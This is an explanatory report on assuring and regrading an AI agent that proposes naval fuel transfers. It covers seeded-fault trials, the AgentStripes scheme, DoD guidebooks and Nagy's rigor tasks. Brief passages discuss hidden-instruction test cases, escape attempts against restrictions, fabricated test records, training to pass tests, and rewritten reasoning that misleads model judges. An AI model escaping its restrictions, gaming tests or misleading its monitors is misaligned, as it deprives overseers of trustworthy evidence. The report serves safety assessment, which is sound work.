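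The grade would come up for revision when the real agent reaches testing. Assessors would repeat the seeded-fault trial, inspect the installed connections and test whether the agent can find a way around the trips. If the results met the standard, the grade would become 3. In service, several kinds of event would reopen it:

| Event | Why the old evidence may not apply | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains or replaces the model | The trials covered a different version | Return to 2 until the new version passes its tests |
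| The agent gets a new tool or connection | It may have a new route to the valves or to the crew | Inspect the connection and revise the hazard list |
| Proposals rise from 200 to 400 a day | An officer with 100 minutes for reviews has 15 seconds for each instead of 30 | Repeat the seeded-fault trial at the new workload |
| A command reaches a valve without approval | A limit that builders were relying on has failed | Return to 2 at once |
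| Twelve months pass without a review | The agent's stored notes and the officers' habits may have changed | Repeat the trials |

American policy on autonomous weapons already has triggers of this kind. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense quotes in the guidebook, requires checks after any change that critical safety features have not degraded. Each new operating state gets its own tests, and changes to how the system moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. The owner must also monitor for changes in the design or the surroundings that require more testing. The directive covers only weapons, but the Department recommends applying its principles to all autonomous systems.

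Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, pointed out that an agent with a lasting memory can change its behaviour while its software version stays the same. Regression testing normally starts when somebody declares a new release, so nobody would know to repeat the tests after such a change.

One remedy they discussed is for the ship to keep a frozen copy of the fuel agent as it was when it passed its tests, including the contents of its memory. Every week, engineers would run both the copy and the working agent several times on a sample of recent situations. The grade would be reopened if the two differed by more than the usual variation between runs.

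An approval rate is a poor trigger by itself. Richard and colleagues noted that it rises both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, and that approving nearly everything in effect gives the system the authority to decide. Seeded faults can show which is happening, because officers who still read the requests will refuse the faulty ones even if they approve almost everything else.

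### Grading the evidence as well as the agent

The proposal closest to earned relaxation is a maturity scheme from October 2026. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, graded one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. More stripes mean better-supported engineering, not more control over a hazard. Assessors rate 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, such as whether a run has a limit and whether consequential actions wait for approval. Each rating is then multiplied by a credit for the strength of its evidence:

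| Evidence | Credit |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| The developer's own runs, after integrity checks | 0.85 |
| A published set of tests that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| The assessor's tests, or independent tests | 1.00 |

The score is a weighted average, in which a capability of high severity counts three times as much as one of low severity. The formula is:

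score = 100 × Σ(w × e × r/3) / Σw

Here r is the rating, e is the credit and w is the severity weight of 1, 2 or 3. Every 12.5 points earn one stripe, but minimum requirements can limit the total. A fuel agent with 60 points would earn four stripes from its score, but would get no more than two if nobody had demonstrated its safety behaviours in actual runs.

Observed behaviour can therefore raise or lower the grade. Runs can raise the limit, and a test in the assessor's sandbox can lower a rating that looked good based on the code. The scheme's example is an approval step that exists in the code but is switched off by a setting in production.

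The required demonstrations are fairly light for a hazard that can kill. Assessors repeat each scenario at least five times, and the agent must pass every time. An agent that failed 10% of the time would still have a 59% chance of passing five independent attempts at one scenario. For approval, the agent must not take a consequential action without the approval or constraint its developer claims, but it would not fail if an officer approved every proposal without reading it.

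Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 public agents, using only code and documentation, so none could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 had no definite level, because the language models acting as judges had not seen the necessary files. When the judges assessed the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. With a different selection of evidence, only 11 of 22 stayed the same. Naik and colleagues had not calibrated the scheme and advised against using it to accept an agent for deployment.

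Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, combined the evidence in a different order. They set the autonomy level from the agent's configuration, and a higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. The results then decide whether the agent is approved, conditionally approved or rejected, but they don't change its level. The fuel agent would be at the lowest level, "Suggest", because a person has to approve every action, so it would face the easiest tests even if the officer had stopped reading. A level set too low therefore also weakens the tests that might have revealed the mistake.

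### What the American guidebooks allow

The Department of Defense published two guidebooks on testing in 2025, and neither is a directive. One of them, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, because a small change in a learned model's input can sharply change its output. It also recommends testing whether human control is practical under realistic conditions, which on the ship would include the end of a long watch. When developers revise a model, someone has to judge whether it needs validating again. The guidebook refers readers to MIL-STD-882E for details of safety engineering, so the control category presumably still comes from the design.

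The guidebook for autonomous systems gives observed behaviour a more direct role through "task-based certification". A system first gets permission for a few tasks and earns more by performing well, much as a trainee does. Testers can withhold permission for any task where the evidence is too weak. The fuel agent might start with transfers in port, then add calm seas, and never get permission for storms. This changes what the agent may do, but not its control category. A navy could combine the two by grading each permitted task separately. Good evidence from port would justify a 3 in port without relaxing the grade at sea.

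The Department of Defense also gives a good reason to keep analysing designs. Before the test flights of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a team of experts studied how people and software shared control. After the mandatory safety reviews, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some of the handovers between person and software were ambiguous. It was much better to find such problems by analysing the design than to discover them from the aircraft's behaviour in flight.

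Richard and colleagues examined 240 testing practices from 26 documents and concluded that agents weaken eight assumptions behind these practices, including that evidence stays current and that an operator can intervene in time. They did not propose a grade, but they treated the decision to use a system as one that the system's owner must keep making. Under one option they reviewed, an agent's behaviour could trigger a new accreditation. However, they inferred most of the problems from documents instead of running experiments, and they left methods for testing human supervision to later research. For the fuel agent, category 3 depends on evidence from such tests.

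### Training to the test and grading one's own work

Under AgentStripes, some tests must be new to the developer, which makes it harder to train an agent specifically to pass them. These tests include at least 20 cases in which outside text contains hidden instructions, and at least 10 programs, written by the assessor, that try to escape the agent's restrictions.

Developers may also submit their own records, which are the cheapest evidence for stripes 3 and 4. A digital fingerprint ties the records to one version of the agent, and the assessor reruns a random sample where possible. If a tenth of the records were false and a rerun always exposed a false one, 20 reruns would expose at least one about 88% of the time. Fabricated records that escaped detection could earn an agent at most four stripes.

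A supplier cannot easily train a model to pass the ship's seeded-fault trial, because the result depends on the officers. But the supplier could choose obvious faults, or coach officers on the faults it planned to use. The assessor should write the faults and keep them secret until the trial.

Choosing the assessor is harder. Naik and colleagues distinguished between developers, adopters and third parties independent of both, and reserved the top level for agents whose safety behaviours had passed independent tests. The navy would be an adopter, with less reason than the supplier to exaggerate the agent's safety, but it may want the ship at sea by a certain date. It would be reasonable to let anyone submit evidence for a stricter grade, but to let only an independent assessor approve a looser one.

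Language models could help the assessor search the records, but they should not decide on a relaxation by themselves. Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewriting an agent's reasoning, without changing its actions, raised model judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

### The cost of a late change

A late move from category 3 to category 2 could require new analysis or a redesigned console, or delay the voyage. If the evidence is right, though, the danger existed before the grade changed. Measures such as adding a second reviewer or halving the number of transfers can reduce the risk on the ship while the supplier does the extra work. Assessors would have to test the two reviewers together.

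Frequent updates are a more serious difficulty. A supplier that retrained the agent every month would replace it long before a 100-day seeded-fault trial finished. If each update cancelled all the evidence, the agent could never earn a 3. The navy could require less frequent updates, but that would delay useful repairs. Or it could keep the evidence about the officers if, on replayed voyages, the new version's mistakes were about as common and as hard to notice as the old version's. That exception seems reasonable for a small update, but not for a new model.

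One option Richard and colleagues reviewed is to authorise a limited range of changes in advance. For instance, the supplier might be allowed to correct the wording of log entries but not to change how the agent estimates tank levels. The Department of Defense recommends a related method, code isolation, in which developers separate critical from noncritical software so that noncritical changes need less testing. Isolation would save little testing unless the supplier used separate models for the logs and the transfers.

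### Giving a stricter grade useful tasks

A stricter grade achieves little if the extra work is analysing code that reveals almost nothing about a neural network. The US Navy's ordnance safety office paid for two years of research into more suitable tasks, using the same fictional package-carrying robots as the earlier Navy analysis. The research produced fourteen "level of rigor" tasks for AI, which Nagy (2022) presented at a symposium on defence purchasing in the slides *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*. A CDRL is the list of documents a contractor must deliver.

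| Tasks | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Decide whether a function counts as AI, then justify using AI and giving it that much autonomy |
| 4, 7 and 14 | Work through questions about good practice in development, data and algorithms |
| 5, 6 and 9 | Rank the features the model should learn from, check whether data on them will be available in use, and set requirements for missing or sparse data |
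| 8 and 10 to 12 | Set test data aside before developers use any of it, count each kind of error, measure how well the model separates its categories, and balance underfitting against overfitting |
| 13 | Use a set format for analysing the subsystem's hazards |

The first nine tasks would go into an AI Development Plan, a contract document separate from the usual software plan. In the paper that accompanied the slides, also called *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, Nagy offered the plan as a replacement for the ad hoc methods projects then used, which he called dangerous. This is a more modest aim than replacing the code analysis in MIL-STD-882E. To substitute the tasks for that analysis, a navy would need formal approval for a tailored table.

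Nagy also defined five levels of confidence. Level 1 uses all fourteen tasks across five stages, from requirements to testing. Level 2 uses the same tasks but skips the coding stage, and level 5 uses only tasks 1 to 4. If a navy matched these levels to the criticality indices, moving the fuel agent from category 3 to category 2 would add six tasks at the coding stage. All six also appear at earlier or later stages, so under the stricter grade the project would mostly repeat work it was already doing.

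Many of the tasks suit a model that sorts inputs into a few categories. The research project's training data had five categories and 17 features, but a general model that plans fuel transfers has no short list of either, and its supplier may not have the training data. The ship's engineers could still adapt some of the tasks, for example by counting how often the agent labels a dangerous transfer as safe. They would also have to add trials of the officers, because the fourteen tasks include checking whether a person could supervise the system but not how well that person does it.

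Before making the fourteen tasks compulsory, a navy could also test them by planting known defects in several fuel agents' training data. Separate teams could then carry out the standard's code analysis and the tasks, and the navy could compare how many defects each team finds and at what cost.
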